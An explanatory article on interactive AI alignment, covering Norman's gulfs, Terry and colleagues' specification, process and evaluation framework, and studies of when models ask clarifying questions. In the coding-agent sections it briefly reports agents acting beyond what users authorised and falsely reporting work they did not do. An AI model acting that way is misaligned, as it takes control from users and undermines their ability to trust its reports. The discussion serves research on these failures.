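# Interactive AI alignment: conveying goals to an AI, steering how it works and checking what it produces

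## What does it mean to align an AI while using it?

Interactive alignment is the work that a person and an AI system do together, during use, to make the system behave as the person wants. Someone who asks a chatbot for a program, gets the wrong thing and explains the request again is doing interactive alignment, usually with little help from the software. The idea comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. In *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry, Kulkarni and three colleagues at Google (2023) proposed that designers treat this work as a problem in its own right. They split it into agreeing with the AI on what to produce, agreeing on how to produce it, and checking the result.

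### The interaction cycle and Norman's two gulfs

Terry and colleagues base their proposal on a simple model of computer use. The user gives the system some input, the system processes it, and the user checks the output against their goal, then usually tries again. Because this cycle describes the use of both a pocket calculator and a chatbot, they could use it as common ground between interface design and AI research.

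Most of the trouble in the cycle comes where the person interacts with the machine. Interface designers still use the account of this trouble that Norman (1986) gave in *Cognitive Engineering*. People hold goals in their own terms (a tidy letter, cold milk), while a machine has settings and physical states, so somebody has to translate between the two. The Gulf of Execution is Norman's name for the distance from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. The Gulf of Evaluation is his name for the distance from the machine's state to a judgement about whether it meets the goal.

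Norman's own refrigerator had both gulfs. An owner cares about two temperatures, one in the freezer and one in the fresh food compartment, and the refrigerator had a control labeled for each. But the controls interacted. Norman suspected that the machine had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, so that neither control did quite what its label suggested. The Gulf of Execution was the difficulty of working out which control to turn, and how far. The Gulf of Evaluation was the difficulty of judging the result, because according to the instruction plate the temperature needed 24 hours to settle, and by then owners might have forgotten what they had changed.

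A designer can narrow a gulf by bringing the system closer to the user's way of thinking, and a user can cross it by learning how the system works. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, warned against confusing the two. Their example was an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" while typing "dw" and sees nothing indirect about it. Practice has made the expert faster, but it hasn't brought the interface any closer to ordinary thought. The same caution applies to people who have become good at writing prompts, the typed requests that AI systems take as input.

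### From choosing operations to describing outcomes

Norman also described a person who prints a draft letter, dislikes how it looks and forms the intention "Improve the appearance of the letter." The word processor of the day had no such command, so the writer had to decide that block paragraphs would look better than indented ones, work out that this meant replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file, type the editing commands, and format the file again to check whether the letter looked better. With a current AI system, the writer can type the original intention more or less as it stands.

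In older software, the user picks an operation and the system carries it out. With generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), the user can describe an outcome, and the system determines which operations will achieve it. Terry and colleagues built their proposal around this change.

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen had described the same shift a few months earlier in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023), calling it "intent-based outcome specification". His example was a request for a pulp science fiction cover on which a cowboy wears a space suit and two red moons hang over an airless planet. This would have taken hundreds of commands in the Photoshop of 2021, but an image generator gave him four versions in a few seconds. He disliked the space suits and complained that the tools of the time gave poor support for refining a result over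 several rounds. He also warned that users who leave the method to the system may not know how it produced a result, and so may find the result harder to correct.

"First in 60 years" somewhat overstates how new generative AI's approach is, since database users have been describing outcomes since the 1970s. In *SEQUEL*, the 1974 paper that introduced the forerunner of the database language SQL, Chamberlin and Boyce wrote of an evolution "from procedural to declarative problem specification", meaning from listing the steps to stating the result. To find the employees in a store's toy department, a user names the table to look in, asks for the name column, and adds the condition that the department is "toy", without specifying how to search.

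Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (1979), explained how IBM's experimental database System R filled in the rest. A component called the optimizer considered the possible ways of fetching the data, predicted the cost of each, and chose the cheapest. The prediction was a weighted sum:

cost = page fetches + W × (records retrieved)

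Page fetches represent the work of reading from storage, the number of records retrieved serves as an estimate of processor time, and W sets how much weight processor time gets relative to storage reads.

Letting the machine choose the operations is an old idea, but the choice now seems to affect the result more than it used to. An SQL query has an exact meaning, so the user should get the same rows whichever plan the optimizer picks, though some plans take longer. The request "Write a TODO app" is underspecified, meaning that several different outcomes would satisfy it but the user wants only some of them. The system's choices along the way determine which outcome the user gets.

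Hutchins and colleagues observed that a computer language fitted closely to one kind of task makes that task easy to state but loses generality, so the user may be able to do nothing at all outside its domain. SQL, for example, is convenient for questions about tables but useless for drawing pictures. A prompt in ordinary English can ask for almost anything, but it is less precise. *Intent by Discovery*, a later essay by Nielsen, gives the example of "Plan my Chicago trip", which leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move and whether the system may buy tickets or only suggest them. Nielsen also argues there that the user has turned from an operator into a supervisor, as getting work done becomes easy and judging whether it is the right work becomes the bottleneck.

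### What alignment usually means

AI researchers normally use the word "alignment" for the problem of making an AI produce the outcomes that people intend, without harmful side effects, which is broader than getting it to understand a prompt. Terry and colleagues mention the best-known illustration, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. The AI follows its instruction but produces a result nobody wanted. They also quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who listed several candidates for what an AI should align to, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can easily differ from one another.

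Developers mostly work on the problem by changing the model, the trained network that produces the system's answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the blog youngju.dev (2026) describes as the foundation of essentially every chat model in use. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. People then write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

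This kind of training has made a large difference to ordinary users. Early large language models were not especially good at following instructions, and Terry and colleagues count such training among the more effective remedies. But people rate answers before any particular user makes a request. Their ratings can teach a model that "Write a TODO app" calls for working code rather than an essay about productivity, but not whether this user wants a web page or something for a phone. That information has to come from the user or the context, and the interface largely determines how easily it reaches the model. At the time of the proposal, studies of prompting still found that people struggled to work out which wording would get them what they wanted.

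This has led to an attempt to bring the two fields together. In the abstract for an MIT seminar, *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry wrote that the goals of alignment researchers are "not dissimilar" to those of people who design interfaces for the latest AI. Both groups want the system to do what somebody meant.

### Three kinds of alignment and one TODO app

Terry and colleagues attach one kind of alignment to each step of the interaction cycle. In a later version of the paper, they also replace Norman's two gulfs with three to match. In their running example, a user types "Write a TODO app" (a program for keeping a list of tasks) into an AI that writes code.

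**Specification alignment** belongs to the input step and means that the user and the AI agree on the outcome the user wants. This includes the user finding out what the AI can do. After sending a prompt, the user needs to see how the AI has interpreted it and correct any misinterpretation. In the example, the AI replies that it will use JavaScript and HTML, the usual languages of web pages, to write a basic app for adding and deleting items. A user who was picturing due dates and reminders now knows to ask for them. The user can also set constraints on the outcome, for instance that a beginning programmer should be able to understand the code.

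Specification alignment concerns only how well the AI has understood the request, not how well it then performs. It is low when an image generator produces a photorealistic picture but leaves out half of what the user asked for, and it can be high even when the generator includes every requested object but draws them all badly.

**Process alignment** concerns the middle of the cycle, when the system does its work. It means that the user and the AI agree on how to produce the outcome, so the user must be able to see some of the process and, where it matters, change it. The AI might list the libraries (ready-made packages of code) and coding style it plans to use, and let the user choose others. Some users will care about the means for reasons of cost, safety or ethics. Terry and colleagues imagine one who forbids the AI to reproduce code from its training data without proper attribution. Other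 users want to control particular steps, perhaps because they enjoy the work and want to keep feeling that they made the result. They might edit an outline of the program in near-English and have the AI rewrite the code to match. Terry and colleagues call this kind of editable stand-in a surrogate process.

**Evaluation alignment** belongs to the last step and means helping the user verify and understand what the AI has produced. The 2023 version of the paper called it "evaluation support", arguably a more accurate name, since the AI itself need not change. The authors included it because an interaction has not succeeded until the user can tell whether the AI met the goal. For the TODO app, verification support could mean running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, and letting the user try adding and deleting a task. Comprehension support could be comments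 in the code, a summary in plain English or a diagram of how the parts fit together. Comprehension is the stronger requirement, since many people could confirm that the app works without being able to understand any of its code.

The form of the output matters a good deal at this step. Hutchins and colleagues described an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but whose meter shows only the current level. The operator can work out the rate by watching the meter and subtracting, but a display of the rate itself would remove that work. The user of the TODO app is in a similar position when given several hundred lines of code. They could read the code to work out whether the delete button works, but pressing the button is much quicker.

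None of this has to happen before the AI starts. An AI that writes code may do better to produce a first attempt straight away and let the user change the request or the result, since a wrong attempt does almost no harm. When an action is expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo, Terry and colleagues want the user to be able to check the AI's plan first.

### What the proposal leaves out

Terry and colleagues consider only one person using one AI to accomplish a specific goal. They recognise that an AI system also affects others, including its makers, bystanders and society at large, but the three definitions refer only to the user. To keep the problem manageable, they also limit their coverage of AI safety, of malicious or deceptive AI and of specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as literally stated but defeats the purpose. They describe these topics as critical.

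The restriction seems reasonable for a TODO app, but it has consequences. The reply about JavaScript and HTML helps the user only if the AI then writes what it described, and the list of libraries helps only if it matches the ones the AI uses. An AI that misreported its plans could appear well aligned on both counts. And because the user's own goal is the measure of success, a system could do well on all three parts while helping someone do harm. Deciding which goals an AI should refuse to serve requires weighing the interests of people outside the conversation.

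## How well does the three-part division describe real AI systems?

The division works well as a set of questions to ask about an interface, but less well for sorting its features, because one feature often belongs to more than one part. It also gives little guidance on what changes when somebody uses the same AI for months.

### Three gulfs in place of two

Terry and colleagues divide Norman's Gulf of Execution in two because users have to tell an AI what they want and, if they care about the method, also control how it works. The **Specification Gulf** is the difficulty of getting a goal across to the AI, which includes finding out what the AI can do. The **Process Gulf** is the difficulty of controlling a system that works very differently from its user. They replace the Gulf of Evaluation with the **Validation Gulf**, the difficulty of verifying and understanding what the AI has produced.

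The paper's example of a Process Gulf is the diffusion model, a common kind of image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. A painter who wants a smaller hat knows which part of the canvas to repaint, but would not know what to change in the noise.

The three gulfs don't correspond exactly to Norman's two, because the Process Gulf also extends into his Gulf of Evaluation. Knowing how an AI reached an answer can help the user judge it. For instance, if the AI worked through a series of reasoning steps, the user can check them for mistakes.

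The Validation Gulf can arise because the output is in a form that takes people a long time to understand, like the code of the TODO app, or because the user lacks the expertise to evaluate it. In the second case, presenting the output differently may not help much.

Terry and colleagues suspect that nobody will be able to bridge their gulfs completely once AI is advanced enough, whereas Norman expected good design to bridge his. A very general system might have too many uses to explain to its user, including some its developers never trained it for. When they wrote, even specialists could not interpret the inner workings of modern networks, and future systems may produce work that many users cannot check. Terry and colleagues treat these conjectures as a reason to narrow the gulfs as far as possible, by improving the model or the interaction. Developers have narrowed the Specification Gulf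 in both ways, by training models to follow instructions and by building systems that ask clarifying questions.

### Before, during or after

Terry and colleagues allow the three parts to be ordered much more freely than the interaction cycle suggests. The cycle runs from specification to process to evaluation, but specification alignment can happen before the AI acts, while it acts or afterwards, when the user can see from a first draft how the AI understood the request.

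Process alignment can also come late, sometimes because the user doesn't know enough to do it earlier. Terry and colleagues imagine a generator that lists the training data that most influenced each output. A user might object to some of those sources, perhaps for copyright reasons, but would struggle to name them before seeing the list. The user could then exclude them and run the generator again.

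Even checking can begin before the AI finishes its work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) gives the example of WaitGPT, a research system that displays data-analysis code as the model writes it, so the user can correct the code during the run.

Terry and colleagues use "appropriate levels of alignment" to mean enough agreement for the task without so many questions and confirmations that they slow the user down. In effect, the designer weighs the effort of reaching agreement before the system acts against the effort of correcting a mistake afterwards.

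However, a quick first attempt may have a drawback that this comparison misses. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) cite psychological research in which people became fixated on the first solution they saw and explored fewer alternatives. Somebody who receives a passable draft may polish it and never consider a different one. The researchers expect this to be worst for users with only a vague idea of what they want, who are also the most likely to send a short prompt and see what comes back. They did not test this with language models, but it seems a good reason to treat a request for a speech differently from a request for a sorting function.

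### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The October 2023 version divided specification alignment into the outcome the user wants and the constraints on that outcome. It divided process alignment into "means alignment", which covers whether the AI's methods are acceptable to the user, and "control alignment", which covers whether the user has practical controls over particular steps. The September 2024 version dropped all four subdivisions and renamed evaluation support "evaluation alignment". It also expanded the set of gulfs, which in 2023 had consisted of Norman's pair and the Process Gulf.

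Dropping the split between outcome and constraints loses little. In the 2023 version, the outcome was a working TODO app "in HTML and JavaScript", and a constraint was that a beginner could understand the code, but the choice of language seems to fit equally well as a constraint. The split between means and control was more useful. A user who forbids the AI to copy code without attribution cares about the means but may not want to control any step. An interface could satisfy that user by reliably enforcing that one rule, without offering any controls.

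The 2024 version also took up the idea of bidirectional alignment from a June 2024 literature review, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) started with 34,213 papers, mostly from 2019 to January 2024, and narrowed them down to 411. They complained that researchers usually treat alignment as static and one-way, as though people had fixed goals and only the AI needed to change. Their framework covers both the familiar aim of aligning AI to humans and that of aligning humans to AI, which means helping people, including those who never use the system, to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

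Terry and Morris were among the review's many co-authors, and the review took its working definition of alignment from their 2023 paper, which presented the first version of interactive alignment. The second version then drew on the review. The 2023 version already expected users to learn what an AI can do, but the review's second direction is much broader and includes changes in how people think and how society works. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which presented the framework at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, still listed the design of long-term interaction among the significant gaps in research.

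### Midjourney and the Copilot of 2023

Terry and colleagues tried out their division on products that people were already using. One was Midjourney, which generates several images from a typed prompt. They examined four of its features:

- "Variations" produces more images like one the user has picked.
- "Shorten" highlights the parts of a prompt that had the most influence on the result.
- "Describe" works in the opposite direction: the user uploads an image and gets four prompts that might produce something like it.
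- "Chaos" is a setting for how much the images in a set differ from one another.

They counted Midjourney's variations and shorten features as specification alignment after the fact. Variations let users point to a style they cannot put into words, and shorten shows users whose prompt failed which words mattered. The describe feature helps people learn to write prompts. They counted the chaos setting as a limited form of process control, and noted that Midjourney didn't help users predict what a particular value would do. They found nothing designed for evaluation, but thought this mattered less for images because people can look them over quickly.

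Classifying the chaos setting as process control seems doubtful. Someone who raises it wants a more varied set of pictures, which concerns the outcome, and probably doesn't care how the model produces them. PromptPaint, a research system that lets users switch prompts partway through generation, is a clearer case of process control.

The analysis was more useful for identifying missing features. Looking for evaluation features led Terry and colleagues to suggest that the interface could link each object in the prompt to its place in the picture, so that users would notice if one was omitted. Looking for ways to control how the generator works led them to suggest letting users restrict it to parts of its training data, such as work by female artists. A designer could have thought of either idea without the framework, but seeing an empty space in a table encourages designers to consider what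 could fill it.

The 2023 version of GitHub Copilot suggested code while a programmer typed. It inferred the goal from the context, so the programmer often didn't have to write a request. The suggestion was both Copilot's interpretation of the goal and its output, and the programmer could accept, ignore or dismiss it. Because each suggestion arrived complete, there was little process to see or steer. The programmer evaluated the suggestion by reading the code.

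Copilot's interface has few alignment features under the three-part division. But Terry and colleagues treat it as an example of striking the right balance, since a programmer needs little more than a glance to deal with a bad suggestion. An interface with few alignment features may therefore be well designed, so counting features is a poor way to judge an interface.

### A coding agent in 2026

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes on a whole task, reading and editing files, running commands and reporting back when it has finished. According to an Anthropic analysis cited in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), users delegated a task in 27% of Claude Code interactions in January 2025 and in 39% that August.

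Mittal and colleagues studied how agents fail the people who delegate to them. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out those describing a failure. It found 4,367, of which 1,989 came from the forum for Claude users. The researchers excluded cases where the agent wasn't able to do the task, because they were studying its conduct, and sorted the failures into 23 categories.

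Mittal and colleagues describe an agent as having discretion at three stages: when it interprets the request and plans the work, when it chooses actions, and when it reports to the user. These stages correspond closely to specification, process and evaluation, although the categories came from users' complaints. The three-part division can accommodate failures at each stage. If a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, for example, it might read the request too broadly and rewrite code that the user wanted left alone. While working, it might make a consequential change without approval, or run for a long time without making progress. When it finishes, it might report doing something it hadn't done.

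The balance between the parts has changed since 2023, however. Midjourney produces pictures, while a coding agent can change files, spend money and have other effects beyond the result the user asked for. A user who checks only that a bug is fixed may miss these effects.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, identifies "delegation regret", dissatisfaction because the agent went beyond what the user had meant to authorise, even though the output wasn't wrong. This finding makes a stronger case for treating process separately than anything in the Midjourney analysis. The students withdrew trust mainly when an action was irreversible and visible to other people. Terry and colleagues had also singled out irreversible actions, but visibility to others is harder to fit into a framework with one user and one AI.

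Agents also make evaluation harder. Mittal and colleagues showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. By contrast, a bad Copilot suggestion was visible on the screen. The researchers used the Reddit posts only to identify kinds of failure. The posts cannot show how common any of these failures are, because people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences.

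### Do the parts separate?

A false report from a coding agent is awkward to classify because it fits two categories. It is a failure of evaluation alignment because the user relies on the report to judge the result, and a failure of process alignment because it misstates what the agent did.

Useful features can also be hard to assign to one part of the division, because a single feature may serve all three. Suppose a user asks an agent for a TODO app, and the agent proposes to add due dates, store the tasks in the browser and test that sorting by date works. This plan shows the user that the agent has understood the need for due dates, lets them object to storing the tasks in the browser, and gives them a list of things to try when the app is ready.

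Terry and colleagues recognised part of this. They wrote that showing the user the AI's intended actions could help with both specification and control, but that the two remain distinct because different processes can produce the same outcome. That seems right, since two users might want identical apps but disagree about whether the agent may download outside code to build them.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether people can tell the three parts apart in practice. They turned the definitions of the parts into scoring rules from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully present) and added five dimensions from other research. Two trained coders used the rules to judge which dimensions eleven AI benchmarks, or standard tests, measure.

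The coders agreed least on specification, where they matched on 8 of the 11 benchmarks, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.577. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They agreed on every benchmark for process and verification, but only one benchmark scored above zero on process and none did on verification, so the coders mostly only had to agree that something was missing.

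A second experiment tested the parts more directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models a set of medical, legal and technical requests under four different sets of standing instructions. The coders scored the 180 resulting transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. These are the average scores for Claude Opus 4.7, with 12 incomplete requests behind each row:

| Instructions to the model | Specification | Process | Verification |
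|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a plain chatbot | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Verification is clearly distinct from the other two parts. Specification and process both rose when the model proposed a plan, as the TODO example would suggest, and the plan raised specification more than the instruction to ask questions did. But asking questions raised specification without changing process, so the two can vary separately.

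Some of this separation comes from the design of the experiment, because the instructions told the model to do roughly what the scoring rules reward. The separation also appeared in only one of the three models. GPT-4o's scores barely changed with the instructions, and Llama 4 Scout scored zero on process in all 60 of its transcripts. The coders judged only text, so the scores don't show whether any user got a better result.

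The coders had to refine the definitions before they could apply them consistently. In one transcript, GPT-4o outlined three steps and immediately carried them out. One coder gave this full marks for process and the other gave it half. They settled on half because the user had no chance to confirm the plan. After tightening several rules in this way and rescoring the transcripts, they agreed on every specification and process score for Claude.

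Three parts may be too few for people who build software with agents. *From Prompt to Process* (2026) compares six frameworks for supporting coding agents on specification, context, roles, execution, validation and portability. Specification, execution and validation match the three parts that Terry and colleagues proposed. Context covers what the agent knows about a project, roles cover which agent does which job, and portability covers whether a team can move its setup to another agent. These matter over the life of a project, and they don't fit easily into a model of one exchange between one user and one AI.

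### Rival divisions

Interactive alignment starts with a user who has a goal and needs to convey it. Subramonyam and colleagues, who posted their paper a month before the first version of the proposal, start a step earlier, with how the user forms an intention. In Norman's full account of action, this step comes after setting a goal and before doing anything. They argue that interface researchers have mostly taken it for granted. With a language model, the user can type a bare goal such as "Write a toast for Taylor" without having thought about the occasion, the length or whether to include jokes.

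They call the resulting problem the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that would get a good result. It consists of three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to frame the task as something the model can do. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output.

The intentionality gap is the most serious challenge to the three-part division, because it links conveying goals to checking output. People who write a toast themselves make many small decisions, which give them standards for judging the result. Those who type one line and receive a finished toast skip these decisions, and may find it hard to say whether the toast could be better, or how. If so, better tools for checking output won't be enough, because the difficulty began before they typed the prompt.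 The argument is theoretical, though it draws on older studies of creative work. In one, artists who spent time handling and rearranging objects before drawing them produced pictures that experts judged more original.

However, none of the three gaps in the gulf of envisioning concerns what the system does between the prompt and the output. The concept therefore describes writing with a chatbot well, but it is a poor fit for delegating to a coding agent, where much of the trouble arises while the agent is working.

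Researchers use both divisions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds the gulf of envisioning to Norman's original two gulfs. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses specification, process and evaluation to cover everything from communicating a goal to verifying the output. It also cites a finding that users' criteria drift as they look at a model's outputs, which fits the view that people work out what they want partly by evaluating the results.

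The most direct extension of the proposal is a position paper from October 2026. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, keep the original three parts as a core loop and add two that work over longer periods:

- **Specification:** how people express what they intend and reach a shared understanding with the agent.
- **Process:** how the agent decides when to act, ask, defer or pause.
- **Evaluation:** how people and agents agree on what counts as success.
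- **Adaptation:** what the agent should carry forward from past interactions and what it should leave behind.
- **Recalibration:** how people update their trust, expectations and behaviour as they learn what the agent can and cannot do.

Long and Chilton also changed the meaning of process, which Terry and colleagues had used mainly for seeing and controlling how the AI produces a result. The new meaning is mainly about authority, such as whether an agent with permission to book a flight may also decide whose card to charge. This suits agents better, but it makes process even harder to separate from specification, because deciding to ask a question now belongs to process while the question itself usually belongs to specification.

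Adaptation may not need to be a separate part, since an agent that remembers a preference is arguably doing specification alignment across several sessions. But memory creates a problem that can't arise in a single exchange. A user may accept a workaround once and keep accepting it because it is convenient, until it becomes the default without anyone deciding that it should. Long and Chilton want users to be able to inspect and edit what an agent has stored, and want the agent to ask occasionally whether an old choice still applies.

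There is a stronger case for treating recalibration as a separate category, because it involves a change in the person. It is close to what Shen and colleagues call aligning humans to AI, though Long and Chilton add that such a change isn't necessarily an improvement. Someone who comes to rely on an agent to remember their preferences, when it cannot do so dependably, has adapted to the agent and is worse off as a result.

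Long and Chilton report no experiments, but the survey by Mittal and colleagues offers a little support. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible. Perhaps using agents teaches people what to look for, or perhaps people who are good at spotting a failure are more likely to know they have experienced it.

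## When should an AI ask what the user means instead of acting?

An AI should ask when acting on a guess would, on average, cause the user more trouble than answering a question. That depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much damage a wrong one would do, so the same model might reasonably ask before booking a flight but not before sorting a list. In tests, though, most models have guessed even when important details were missing.

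### What people leave out

People leave details out of requests partly because writing them down is work. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment*, a later version of their proposal, that describing everything a TODO app should do takes a fair amount of effort. Some users don't know the right technical term or haven't yet decided what they want.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what was missing from real requests. Three junior researchers spent two weeks using a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long answer with citations. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the query. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a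 precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The participants shared only queries that had failed at first, so the study doesn't measure how often requests in general are incomplete.

A system that receives an incomplete request can ask a question, state its interpretation and wait for the user to confirm it, or act and let the user correct the result. A stated interpretation often seems easier on the user than an open question because it gives them something to react to. Long and Chilton imagine someone at Columbia University in New York who wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent proposes flying from LaGuardia to Reagan National for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK would be fine if it saved at least $100. They might not have thought to mention that trade-off if the agent had only asked for their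 budget.

But a concrete proposal, like a quick first draft, can keep the user from considering alternatives. For example, a traveller comparing airports may not think of taking the train.

### Horvitz's threshold

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated the choice between asking and acting as a calculation under uncertainty. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in.

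If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is

value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The value of doing nothing has the same form. Acting is the better choice once p passes a threshold p*, at which the two values are equal. Solving for it gives

p* = H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it and B is the benefit of acting when they do, both measured against doing nothing.

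The calculation can also include asking. Asking is usually worth less than taking the right action immediately, because it interrupts the user, but more than taking the wrong one. This produces two thresholds for p. The system should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

Someone who types a request to a chatbot clearly wants something, so the system mainly has to choose between acting and asking. Here p is the probability that it has understood the request. Suppose a right action is worth 10 to the user, a wrong one is worth −30, and asking is worth 8 whatever the user meant (10 for the right result, minus 2 for the interruption). Acting is then worth 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, which is more than 8 only if p is above 95%. If a wrong action is worth −2 instead, acting is worth 12p − 2, and the threshold falls to about 83%.

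If the action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of somebody's photographs, and a mistake carries a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 99.8%. To act without asking, the system would have to be wrong less than about once in 500 times. Few systems can estimate their own reliability that precisely, so in practice a system should always ask before such an action. This supports Terry and colleagues, who want the user to check the plan first in these cases.

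A designer can also make a mistake less harmful, for instance by having the system move files to a trash folder or save an email as a draft. Horvitz recommended minimising the harm from poor guesses and "doing less" when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

The calculation is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate. In the example where a wrong action is worth −30, a system that is 97% confident will act. If it is right only 80% of the time, acting is worth 2 on average, while asking is worth 8.

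Some designers of AI agents now use a similar rule. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells an agent to rate how uncertain the request is, from 0 to 1, before taking an action, and requires it to ask the user if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice the request leaves open. The rating measures only uncertainty, so somebody would have to set a lower threshold for actions that are hard to undo.

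An AI can also be confident about what a user wants without having permission to do it, as in Long and Chilton's question of whose card to charge for a flight. A designer could give unauthorised spending a very large penalty in Horvitz's calculation, but someone would still need to tell the system the limits of what the user has permitted.

### How often models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and assistants establish that they understand each other. The study used two sets of real conversations with OpenAI models (WildChat and Bing Chat logs) and a third set, MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. A small OpenAI model labelled each turn, for example as a clarification, a follow-up question or a repair (a user correcting a misunderstanding). Three of the researchers checked the labels by annotating ten conversations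 from each set by hand.

In the conversations with AI, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Shaikh and colleagues describe the models as three times less likely to clarify than humans, but this compares assistants with the people they were assisting. The human assistants in the MultiWOZ dataset also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users made repairs in 18% of their turns when talking to an AI and in 3% when talking to a person. The tasks in the three sets differed, so they are hard to compare directly, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models wrote more to cover for uncertainty.

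Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, whether the user would next correct the AI, clarify something or build on the answer, and kept the requests it predicted correctly with the most confidence. A model being tested passes if it asks a suitable question when the benchmark requires one and answers directly when it doesn't.

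The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from chance. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed but only 2% of the time when one was needed. When the researchers used their predictor to tell a small Llama model when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%. This test favoured the predictor, because a predictor of the same kind had chosen the tasks.

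Some of the Rifts benchmark's judgements are debatable. It includes "I need to remove a heart", which plainly needs a clarifying question, but also "What causes tailbone pain?" Many people who ask that would probably be happy with a list of common causes. A low score therefore shows that models rarely ask, but not that asking would have helped every time.

Newer models seem to do the same. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but overwhelmingly answer them directly when simply given the question. Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

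Wen and colleagues removed scope, technical terms and preferences from research questions and gave the altered questions to three agents. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of them, depending on the benchmark, and the two smaller agents on 2% or fewer. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked less than 2% of the time.

The answers got much worse. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's score for covering what the original question needed fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The citations that the researchers could check supported its claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. One original question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, one of the smaller agents wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs.

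Sometimes the agents stated an assumption and carried on, but this didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed the worst gaps, which would have been harder to fill anyway. Also, nobody in the experiment could correct the assumption, and allowing correction is the main reason to state one. A user who first reads the assumption at the top of a finished report can correct it only after waiting for the report.

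### Coding agents

The effect of asking is easy to measure in software, because tests can show whether the code works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 500 well-described problems from real Python projects as vague summaries. Agents received either the full description, only the summary, or the summary plus a simulated user who knew the full description. Requiring agents to question this user raised success by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. With this questioning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions.

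Without such an instruction, the agents almost never asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore gave them a random mix of full and vague descriptions and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. "Missed" is the share of vague descriptions on which the agent failed to ask, and "needless" is the share of full descriptions on which it asked anyway:

| Model | Told it may ask: missed / needless | Told that asking is critical: missed / needless |
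|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 10% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

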